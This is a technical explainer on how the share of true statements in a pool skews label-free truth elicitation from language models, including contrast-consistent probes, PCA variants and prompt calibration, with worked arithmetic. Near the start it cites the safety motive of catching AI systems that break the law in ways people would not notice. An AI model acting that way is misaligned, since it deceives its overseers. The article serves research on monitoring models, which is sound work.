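# How unknown base rates of true statements distort unsupervised truth elicitation

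## Finding truth without labels, and why the share of true statements matters

Label-free elicitation, often called unsupervised elicitation, means getting a language model's judgement of what is true without any externally labelled examples of the task. Developers normally teach a model to judge something, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is right, by showing it examples that people have already marked. That only works if people can mark them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common human mistakes, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. Making the model more capable does not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective. They proposed looking for truth in what the model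 has already learned.

Human labels can be poor on some tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a label-free method reached 80%, the same as a model given the correct labels. Safety researchers are interested in uses with higher stakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mention spotting malicious code and catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

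There are three main families of methods. Probing methods fit a small classifier, usually linear, to a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The best known is Contrast-Consistent Search, from Burns and colleagues. Prompting methods ask the model directly, compare its scores for "Yes" and "No", and adjust those scores for any general leaning towards one answer. Self-labelling methods, such as Internal Coherence Maximization from Wen and colleagues, feed the model's predictions back to it as examples or training labels for its next round of predictions.

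Why read activations at all, when one could just ask? Mostly because answers are fragile. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of a prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe on the same model held steady at about 83%. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, told models to say "No" for correct and "Yes" for incorrect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' answers then separated right from wrong at 0.62, and a readout of their activations at 0.78. (Fitting that readout did take labels. Only the step that removed the effect of the instruction did without them.)

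Most of the early evidence for label-free methods comes from data in which about half the statements are true. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that a simple self-labelling method closed 83–100% of the accuracy gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones, but they warned that all their results came from idealized conditions, including roughly balanced training sets. These results leave open whether the methods work as well on unbalanced data, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

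### The base rate, and a confusion about contrast pairs

The base rate π of a pool of statements is the share of them that are true. The training base rate is the base rate of the pool someone fits a method on, and the deployment base rate is that of the pool they later use it on. For example, if someone fits a probe on maths solutions of which half are correct, then runs it on the output of a strong model that is right 95% of the time, the training base rate is 50% and the deployment base rate is 95%. If the method labels the same pool it learns from, the two base rates are the same.

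The base rate can do harm even with contrast pairs, which is easy to miss because they look balanced. A contrast pair is the same question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". In an example from Burns and colleagues, the question is "Is 22+59=237?", so the completion ending in "Yes" is false and the one ending in "No" is true. Every pair has exactly one true completion, so half of all completions are true whatever the questions are.

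The completions are balanced, but the base rate that matters is the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes". If every maths solution in a pool is wrong, that base rate is zero, even though half the completions are still true. As Canavan and colleagues observe, every completion that calls a solution correct is then false, and every completion that calls one incorrect is true. The final word of a completion therefore tracks its truth perfectly, and no example in the pool can distinguish the two.

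A few tasks have a fixed base rate by design. When the task is to compare two responses and the pool contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", exactly half the statements are true, however good the responses are. The preference data used by Wen and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues has this structure. In a pool of separate claims, each true or false on its own, the share of true claims can take any value.

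### Scores, cut-offs and what they measure

Label-free methods usually give each statement a truth score, a number that is higher for statements more likely to be true. For a prompting method, the score can be the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For a probe, it can be the difference between the two activations of a contrast pair, measured along one direction in activation space. Statements that score above a cut-off count as true, and the rest count as false.

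Once there is a cut-off, one can measure the hit rate h, the share of true statements called true, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of false statements called true. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes them in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = π × h + (1 − π) × (1 − f)

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

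For example, a pool might contain five true statements with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and five false ones with scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. The true statement scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible true-false pairs, so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Including nine copies of each true statement in the pool, or nine copies of each false one, changes only the base rate.

| Pool | Base rate | Accuracy, cut-off 0.50 | Accuracy, cut-off 0.62 | Accuracy, cut-off 0.82 | AUROC |
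|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true, 5 false | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0.88 |
| 45 true, 5 false | 90% | 94% | 96% | 64% | 0.88 |
| 5 true, 45 false | 10% | 46% | 64% | 96% | 0.88 |

With the cut-off at 0.50, the same scores give excellent accuracy in one pool and worse accuracy than a coin toss in another. Cut-offs of 0.62 and 0.82 perform equally well on the balanced pool, so a test on balanced data gives no reason to prefer either. On the skewed pools, the choice between them changes accuracy by 32 percentage points.

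AUROC does not change with the base rate because it only compares one class with the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as one minus the average false-alarm rate when the cut-off is set at the score of each true statement in turn. (In the example those rates are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.12.) The formula does not include π. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared metrics across base rates and found that AUROC was flat apart from small fluctuations where positive cases were extremely scarce. This holds only for fixed scores. If a skewed training pool leads a method to learn different scores, its AUROC can fall.

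A real model can rank statements well and still have a useless cut-off. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100% and its accuracy was 50%. Yet the gap between its output scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. All the gaps lay on the "YES" side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81%. If 95% of the conclusions had been valid, answering "YES" every time would have given 95% accuracy and hidden the problem.

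The same experiment somewhat weakens the case for probing. A probe trained with labels on that model's activations reached 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the model's output scores, but in a model with 8 billion parameters the figures were 0.99 and 0.98. On this task at least, much of the knowledge that seemed hidden inside the model was already present in its output scores but obscured by a badly placed cut-off.

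### When false statements are rare

Accuracy can also stay the same while most of a detector's flags become wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false statements (h) and 10% of true ones (f). Out of 10,000 statements, half of them false, it flags 4,500 false ones and 500 true ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 1% are false, it flags 90 of the 100 false statements and 990 of the 9,900 true ones, so only about 8% of its 1,080 flags are right.

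Bayes' rule gives the general form. The chance that a flagged statement really is false is

(1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − h)]

The calculation is quicker in odds. A flag is nine times as likely on a false statement as on a true one, so it multiplies the odds of falsehood by nine. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. A flagged statement is therefore probably false in the first pool and probably true in the second, even though the flag is equally strong evidence in both.

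The usual summary metrics, accuracy and AUROC, do not reflect this. The detector's accuracy is 90% in both pools because it makes errors at the same rate on true and false statements, and its AUROC is also unchanged. For even half its flags in the second pool to be correct while it still catches 90% of the false statements, the share of true statements it flags would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) records that several researchers have advised against AUROC for rare events because it ignores how hard it is to catch most of the cases while keeping most of the alarms correct. That is a fair objection to treating AUROC as a guarantee of useful alarms, but AUROC is still a sound measure of ranking.

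The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scores a claim by how much more probable a model finds its wording after a description of factual statements than after a description of non-factual ones. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the claim is true are this evidence plus log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the base rate of true claims. The second term is zero when π is one half, so leaving it out assumes that half the claims are true. Srey and colleagues left it out and varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.1 on balanced data to 0.4 at the extreme. Putting in the correct base rate, which they knew because they had built the pools of claims themselves, brought the error as low as 0.04 with no retraining and no change in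 AUROC.

### Label shift

The detector example carried a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from one pool to another, which assumes that the pools differ only by label shift. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the base rate changes, but true statements as a group look the same as before, and so do false ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines it formally as a change in P(Y), the distribution of the labels, while P(X|Y), the distribution of the inputs within each class, stays the same. Since h and f each describe a single class, label shift does not change them, and estimators of the base rate that use a labelled reference set rely on this.

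Other changes in data cause different problems. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance that any given input is true stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts that come from a different social media platform. Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, as "local news" does between newspapers in different towns.

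If a new pool of maths solutions has fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds as before, that is an example of label shift. If the remaining mistakes are also subtler, this is no longer label shift, and the old false-alarm rate no longer applies. González and colleagues concede that the label-shift condition is difficult to meet or verify in practice. It is even harder to verify without labels, because checking that false statements look the same as before requires knowing which ones are false.

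### Base rates in use

In real pools, either label can heavily outnumber the other. Canavan and colleagues expect most of the code available for training a detector of malicious code to be harmless, and they test methods on command sequences of which 99% or all are safe. Answers from a good model are mostly correct. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* put the share of incorrect claims between 4.5% and 12.9% for four models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. Newer models have since replaced those, which is one reason not to reuse a base rate from one year to the next. Claims that professional fact-checkers take up are mostly wrong. Of the 214,646 claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the checkers rated 76.3% false and 4.3% true, with the rest unclear.

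Pools of the same general kind can contain very different shares of true statements. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at posts on X that users had doubted enough to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether they were true. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Grok can be wrong, but using a second AI system's judgements as the reference gave almost the same share, 50.2%. Wack and Warren also cite counts in which true or mostly true verdicts made up only 11% of the articles at the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 29% at its counterpart Snopes. All of these pools consist of disputed claims, and they differ largely in who picked the claims and why.

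People can estimate the base rate by checking a random sample by hand only if they can tell true statements from false ones. Label-free elicitation is meant for cases where they cannot, so a wrong guess about the base rate may never be discovered. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until a method fails catastrophically.

The base rate of true statements affects label-free methods in three places: the direction a method finds, the cut-off it uses, and the labels it feeds back to itself. A probe trained on an unlabelled pool looks for the direction in activation space that best fits some pattern in that pool. A skewed training base rate can change which direction that is, making the scores themselves worse in a way that no cut-off can fix. Even when the scores rank statements well, the number of wrong verdicts at a given cut-off depends on the deployment base rate.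 Wen and colleagues note that giving every item the same label can score well on their measure of how predictable the labels are from one another, so a self-labelling method that starts with too many "true" labels may reinforce that mistake in the next round.

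## How centring activations ties contrast-pair probes to balanced data

Contrast-pair probes first centre the activations by subtracting the average over all "Yes" completions from each "Yes" completion, and likewise for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the final word. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, centring removes only that effect. Otherwise, it also removes part of the difference between true and false completions, which affects both the direction a probe finds and the threshold it should use.

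### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses a list of yes-no questions and a trained language model, whose weights it does not change. Burns and colleagues first turn each question q into a contrast pair, in which x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ in "No". (Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review.) They then run both completions through the model and record its activations at the last word or word fragment, which gives two long lists of numbers, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

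The lists differ for two reasons. One completion ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is large and of no interest, so a method that looks for whatever separates the two completions would probably find it first. Centring deals with it:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all the "Yes" completions in the pool, and μ⁻ is the average over all the "No" completions. After each average is subtracted from its own group, both groups have an average of zero and no longer form two separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which leaves the averages at zero, but they consider this step less essential.

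A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the completion is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector θ picks out a direction in activation space, b is a constant known as the bias, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

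consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 for such a pair. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. Neither loss uses labels. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest total loss.

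To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and cuts at 0.5:

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), and because σ always increases, that happens exactly when

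θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

CCS classifies each pair by projecting the difference between its two centred activations onto θ and thresholding the result at zero, so the learned bias b does not affect the classification.

Fry and colleagues also advise against treating p as a probability. On one set of questions, their probes gave more confident outputs for a model's encoder activations, where their accuracy was 52.3%, than for its decoder activations, where it was 97.8%. Averaging p over a pool of statements is therefore not a valid way to find the pool's base rate.

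### The principal-component variant, and the scores of 2022

If only the pair differences matter, one can analyse them directly. Burns and colleagues tried this too. They compute φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every question and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. Then they measure each difference along that direction and cut at zero. (Neither method settles which side of zero means "Yes".)

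Nothing in this procedure mentions truth or consistency. The hope is that two completions of the same question are nearly identical apart from the last word and their truth, so that once centring has dealt with the word, truth accounts for most of the remaining variation. Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, found a further justification in a standard identity:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

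PCA favours directions along which the two completions' scores vary a lot and one score tends to be high when the other is low. It therefore rewards something like negation consistency without explicitly requiring it.

In the original tests, over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the PCA variant 70.1%, and a probe trained with labels 83.7%. These figures are dated, since the models were from the generation of T5 and GPT-J, and Burns and colleagues had balanced the labels in the datasets. Results on a somewhat later model, Llama-2-7b, vary widely by task. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS on it and got 99% or more on simple factual statements, 87% on film reviews and 54% on a test of whether one text implies another.

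Much of the success of contrast-pair probes seems to come from how the data is prepared. Fry and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.1%, PCA 73.1%, and randomly chosen directions 63.9%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They concluded that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning probably account for most of the performance. It therefore matters how the preparation affects an unbalanced pool.

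### What centring takes away

The following simplified model was devised for this reference, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose that truth occupies a single direction in activation space, with true completions at +t and false ones at −t. The final word also shifts "Yes" completions by +a relative to "No" completions along this direction. Everything else is common to the pair and cancels when the "No" activation is subtracted from the "Yes" activation. Before centring, the difference is therefore a + 2t if the right answer is "Yes" and a − 2t if it is "No".

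Let a be 5 and t be 1, so the difference is 7 when the answer is "Yes" and 3 when it is "No". If five of ten questions have each answer, the average difference is 5, which equals the effect of the word. Centring subtracts it and leaves +2 and −2. If nine of the ten answers are "Yes", the average difference is 6.6, and centring leaves +0.4 for the nine and −3.6 for the one. Centring has then subtracted the word's effect of 5 and another 1.6 that came from truth.

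In general, the average difference is a + 2t(2π − 1), where π is the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes". Centring ought to subtract only a, but it subtracts the whole sum, and the differences end up at

4t(1 − π) for "Yes" questions and −4tπ for "No" questions.

These two points are always 4t apart, so centring doesn't squeeze the clusters together. It slides them along until their weighted average is zero, which puts the larger cluster close to zero and the smaller one far away. The variance that truth contributes to the pair differences is

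π × [4t(1 − π)]² + (1 − π) × [4tπ]² = 16t²π(1 − π).

This is 4t² in a balanced pool and falls to zero as π approaches 0 or 1. If every question has the same answer, truth contributes the same difference to every pair, and centring removes it.

Canavan and colleagues expected the same of a training set containing only wrong maths solutions. In a forum post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that giving the two groups the same mean makes it hard for a classifier to learn to answer "no" to most questions. The algebra supports a slightly stronger claim. The centred pair differences average zero in every direction, so any linear probe's scores also average zero over the pool. Unless all the scores are exactly zero, some are positive and some are negative, so the probe answers "No" to some questions even if "Yes" is right for all of them.

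More sophisticated ways of removing the final word's influence have the same problem. EleutherAI's probing method used LEACE to erase all linear information about which of the two completions an activation came from. If every "Yes" completion in the pool is true, this also erases all linear information about truth.

### The direction: how a weaker feature can win

PCA picks the direction with the most variance, so a loss of variance along the truth direction matters only if another feature competes with it. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated such competition by inserting a sentence into film reviews in which a character, Alice, called the review positive or negative at random. Probes trained on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. Agreement with Alice resembles truth in that exactly one completion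 in each pair has it. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a probe for any yes-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour truth over other such properties, and which feature a probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

The base rate affects how strong a rival feature must be to displace truth. Suppose a rival unrelated to truth places one completion at +r and the other at −r, and favours "Yes" in half the pairs, as Alice did. It contributes a variance of 4r² whatever the base rate. Truth contributes 16t²π(1 − π), or 1.44t² at π = 0.9, so the two are equal when r is 0.6t. A rival must be stronger than truth to displace it in a balanced pool, but it needs only 60% of truth's strength at π = 0.9 and 20% at π = 0.99.

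The switch can be abrupt. If truth and the rival are independent and their directions are at right angles, PCA returns the truth direction when the rival is below the tie point and the rival's direction once it is above. Above the tie point, the scores are unrelated to truth, so AUROC drops to about 0.5 and no cut-off helps.

Farquhar and colleagues give some evidence that a rival's strength can vary by degrees. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, mentioning Alice's view once was not enough to show the effect clearly, so they had to repeat it several times. The model above predicts that fewer repetitions would be enough in a pool where most reviews are positive. Their datasets were balanced, so they did not test this.

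### The same asymmetry in the CCS losses

CCS doesn't explicitly maximise variance, and its consistency loss doesn't depend on the base rate. With π = 0.9, t = 1 and no noise, the completions of a "Yes" question sit at +0.2 and −0.2 after centring, and those of a "No" question at −1.8 and +1.8. The two values in each pair are still equal and opposite, so with the bias at zero the two probabilities add up to one.

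The confidence loss does depend on the base rate. If θ has length 1 and points along truth, the smaller probability is σ(−0.2), or 0.45, in a "Yes" pair, which is close to the 0.5 of a guess, and 0.14 in a "No" pair. Squaring these and averaging over the pool gives a loss of 0.184, compared with 0.072 in a balanced pool. The rival, which is 0.6 times as strong as truth and only tied with it under PCA, has a loss of 0.126, so CCS would select the rival instead of truth.

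This happens because the sigmoid flattens at its ends. At this base rate, the rare "No" questions supply 90% of the variance due to truth, because they lie far from the mean and variance grows with squared distance. Under CCS, extra distance barely improves the loss for pairs that are already confident, so a few very confident pairs cannot offset many uncertain ones. At this length of θ, a rival with just 0.28 of truth's strength would match it under CCS. Noise narrows the difference between the two methods and moves that figure back up towards 0.6.

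This matters more because CCS appears to depend mainly on its confidence loss, not its consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem took five datasets on which CCS performed well and removed one loss at a time. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. They also measured the directions of the resulting vectors and found that the confidence loss pulls CCS towards those in which activations vary most. Researchers at EleutherAI had suspected that variance was an unprincipled criterion, but they also found it important in their tests.

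Two adjustments to CCS do not fix the problem. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that the original confidence loss rewards only probabilities near 0, and so favours low outputs. A probe forced to give every completion the same probability minimises its loss at 0.4. Their symmetric version also rewards probabilities near 1, but the two versions give identical losses for mirror-image pairs, so the skew remains. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the activations' variance along a direction, which should stop a probe from choosing a direction just because the activations vary little along it. But in the illustration, truth and its rival have the same noise, so the relative measure would still favour whichever has more variance in the pair differences.

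### The cut-off: a good ranking cut in the wrong place

Even a probe that finds the right direction can misclassify answers, because it cuts at zero and centring has moved the clusters relative to zero. Without noise, the clusters at +0.4 and −3.6 would still be on the correct sides, but noise can push answers across the cut-off. Suppose the pair difference includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a balanced pool, the clusters lie at +2 and −2, two standard deviations from the cut-off, and the probe answers 97.7% of questions correctly. At π = 0.9, the "Yes" cluster lies only 0.4 standard deviations above zero, so the probe correctly answers 65.5% of "Yes" questions and nearly all "No" questions. Its overall accuracy is 69%, compared with 90% for answering "Yes" every time.

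| Base rate | "Yes" questions at | "No" questions at | Variance due to truth | Strength of a balanced rival that ties under PCA | Accuracy, cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| 70% | +1.20 | −2.80 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 91.9% |
| 90% | +0.40 | −3.60 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 69.0% |
| 99% | +0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 52.1% |

AUROC is 0.998 in every row, because centring a single pool shifts all its scores by the same amount without changing their order. An evaluation that reports only AUROC, like Canavan and colleagues' on command sequences with skewed training sets, can detect a wrong direction but not this error. The table is symmetric, so a base rate of 10% gives the same accuracy as 90%, but with the opposite kind of mistake. At 10%, the probe answers "Yes" to about a third of the questions whose right answer is "No".

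Moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the clusters restores the lost accuracy. At π = 0.9, the midpoint is −1.6 and accuracy returns to 97.7%. A cut-off of about −2.15 does slightly better, at 98.8%, because "Yes" is so common in that pool. But the midpoint lies at 2t(1 − 2π), so calculating it requires both the base rate π and the strength of truth t.

A clustering method might locate the midpoint by itself. K-means, which Farquhar and colleagues tested alongside CCS and PCA, divides the data into two groups to minimise the squared distances to the group centres, and puts the boundary halfway between the centres. It would work on the scores in this example at a base rate of 90% but fail at 99%, because cutting the large cluster in half would then reduce the squared distances by more than separating out the rare 1%.

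### Centring again on new data

Anyone who applies the probe to a pool other than the one it learned from has to decide which averages to subtract. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others to find out whether it had learned something general about truth. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same data. They centred every dataset by its own averages, which did no harm because every dataset was balanced.

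Centring on the new pool can cause many errors when that pool is skewed. The clusters again sit at 4t(1 − π) and −4tπ, where π is now the deployment base rate, even if the probe learned a perfect direction from a balanced training pool. One can instead keep the training averages, as Canavan and colleagues do in their definition. The cluster positions then depend only on the training base rate. The next table applies both choices to the example above, assuming that the probe has the right direction.

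| Training base rate | Deployment base rate | Accuracy, centred again on the new pool | Accuracy, training averages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 69.0% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

Keeping the training pool's averages looks like the better choice if that pool is balanced. It also works for a single new question, whose activation would be exactly zero if it were centred on itself. Centring on a new pool makes each answer depend on the other questions in that pool. A "Yes" question whose noise happens to be −1 scores +1 in a balanced pool and −0.6 in a pool with a base rate of 90%, so the answer changes although the question and the model do not.

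But the training averages are right only if the final word has the same effect in both pools. When the new questions use a different prompt, or end in "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No", the effect a will usually change. If it falls by 1.6 along the truth direction, the clusters of a balanced training pool move from +2 and −2 to +0.4 and −3.6, as if the base rate were 90%. This is presumably why one would centre each dataset separately, but computing new averages assumes that the new pool is balanced.

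Centring within subgroups requires every subgroup to be balanced, which is a stricter assumption than balance across the whole pool. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove rival features by sorting contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Suppose the clusters follow Alice's opinion. Her opinion is constant within each cluster, so centring removes it, as intended. But if Alice is right 90% of the time and half of all the questions have the answer "Yes", the base rate is 90% in the cluster where she says "Yes" and 10% in the other. Each cluster loses 64% of the variance due to truth. The two clusters also shift in opposite directions, which this time changes the order of the scores. With the same noise as before, AUROC over the whole pool falls from 0.998 to about 0.77. Normalising by cluster can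 therefore do harm even in a pool that is balanced overall, if the distracting feature is correlated with truth.

### Where real activations depart from the model

Models may encode truth along more than one direction. Schouten and Bloem replicated an earlier finding that models encode truth and polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) in a shared multidimensional subspace. Centring could then remove one part of the signal and leave another.

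The model also assumes that features add up, and one result of Farquhar and colleagues contradicts this. They ended half their prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", and unsupervised probes learned to tell these apart. Both completions in a pair had the same extra word, so a purely additive effect would cancel in the pair difference and PCA could not have found it. The activations must combine the extra word with the answer before it, so rivals can come from features that contrast pairs seem to eliminate.

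The assumption of equal noise is also a simplification. If false statements scatter more widely than true ones, a threshold at the midpoint between the clusters no longer treats the two classes equally. If one direction is noisier than the rest, PCA can choose it even though it contains no feature. In the example with π = 0.9, truth and noise together have a variance of 2.44 along the truth direction, so PCA would instead choose a direction whose noise variance exceeded 2.44.

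The simplification that matters most is probably that truth takes only two values. A model may represent some false statements as absurd and others as nearly right. If the strength t varies across questions with mean t̄ and variance v, the variance of the pair differences along the truth direction becomes 16t̄²π(1 − π) + 4v. The second term doesn't depend on the base rate. With a mean strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance along this direction is 5 for a balanced pool and 1 for a pool of only false statements. A probe could therefore find the direction from differences between blatant and subtle errors, then use it to rank true statements above false ones.

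This may explain why probes trained only on wrong maths solutions still worked, while training only on correct ones harmed performance, a result that surprised Canavan and colleagues. Solutions can be wrong in many ways. If wrong solutions vary more than correct ones in how strongly the model represents them as wrong, a pool of wrong solutions would keep more of the signal after centring.

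## Methods that assume half the answers are true

Like probes, prompting methods need a correction for the answer word, because a prompt can push a model towards "True" regardless of the statement. The usual corrections move the cut-off without changing how the statements are ranked, so AUROC within a single batch stays the same. Accuracy can change a lot, and several popular corrections improve it only if about half the statements are true.

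### Why a prompt leans towards one answer

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 was biased toward labels that were frequent among the prompt's examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, although half the test reviews were positive. Reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

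More recent models have the same problem. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked language models whether short stretches of computer logs were anomalous. Half were anomalous, but without examples in the prompt, Mistral-Small labeled at least 98% of the stretches anomalous on three of the four datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 92% on one dataset and 11% on another.

Zhao and colleagues found that the three causes typically combine into a simple shift of all the scores. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for both good and bad reviews, but a higher one for good reviews. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. Zhao and colleagues used labels to find that cut-off, and the methods below are meant to find it without labels.

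### Where each rule puts the cut-off

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) puts these corrections into a common form. Let s(x) = log p(True) − log p(False) be the log-odds of "True" for a statement x. Each correction labels x "True" when s(x) > c, and the corrections differ only in the cut-off c.

| Rule | Cut-off c | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | The prompt does not lean |
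| Calibrated zero-shot | Median of s over the pool | Half the pool is true |
| Contextual calibration | s for an input without content, such as "N/A" | The prompt leans equally on "N/A" and on real statements |
| Batch calibration | Mean of s over the batch | Half the batch is true, and true and false statements score symmetrically |

("Calibration" here means something like zeroing a kitchen scale. It does not mean making probabilities match observed frequencies.)

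Burns and colleagues introduced calibrated zero-shot as the baseline for their probe. It picks the positive label when l₊ > l₋ + γ, where l₊ and l₋ are the model's scores for the positive and negative labels, and γ is chosen so that exactly half the predictions are positive. Calibration raised mean accuracy across five models from 62.8% to 67.2%. The gain was largest for DeBERTa, from 68.6% to 76.3%, and smallest for GPT-J, from 53.2% to 56.0%. Their data was balanced, so choosing γ this way effectively supplied the correct base rate.

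Contextual calibration, from Zhao and colleagues, measures the lean directly. They replaced the test review with the string "N/A" and read off the model's probabilities, which ought to be 50% for each label. In their example the model gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides every later probability by the one for the empty input:

q = W p, where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the labels, p_cf lists those for the content-free input, and the method picks the label with the largest entry in q. With two labels, this moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. A review scored 60% "Positive" gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, including an empty string. Their method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage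 points.

Batch calibration takes the reference point from the test statements themselves. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, averaged the model's output over a batch of M unlabelled examples and treated the average as the lean:

p̄(y) = (1/M) × Σ p(y | xᵢ)

The method then divides each label's probability by its batch average and picks the label with the larger result. Zhou and colleagues describe this as equivalent to subtracting the mean log-probability, the version in the table above. The two differ slightly, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. On 13 language tasks, with one worked example of each class in the prompt, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of the smallest PaLM 2 model from 66.2% to 74.4% and of the largest from 75.2% to 81.1%.

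### The cost on a skewed pool

A forced 50/50 split has a simple upper limit on accuracy. Suppose the model ranks every true statement above every false one, and 90 of 100 statements are true. The rule calls the top 50 true, which is correct, and the other 50 false, which is wrong for 40 of them. In general, the number of "True" answers misses the number of true statements by |π − 0.5| of the pool, and each excess or missing answer is an error, so

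accuracy ≤ 1 − |π − 0.5|

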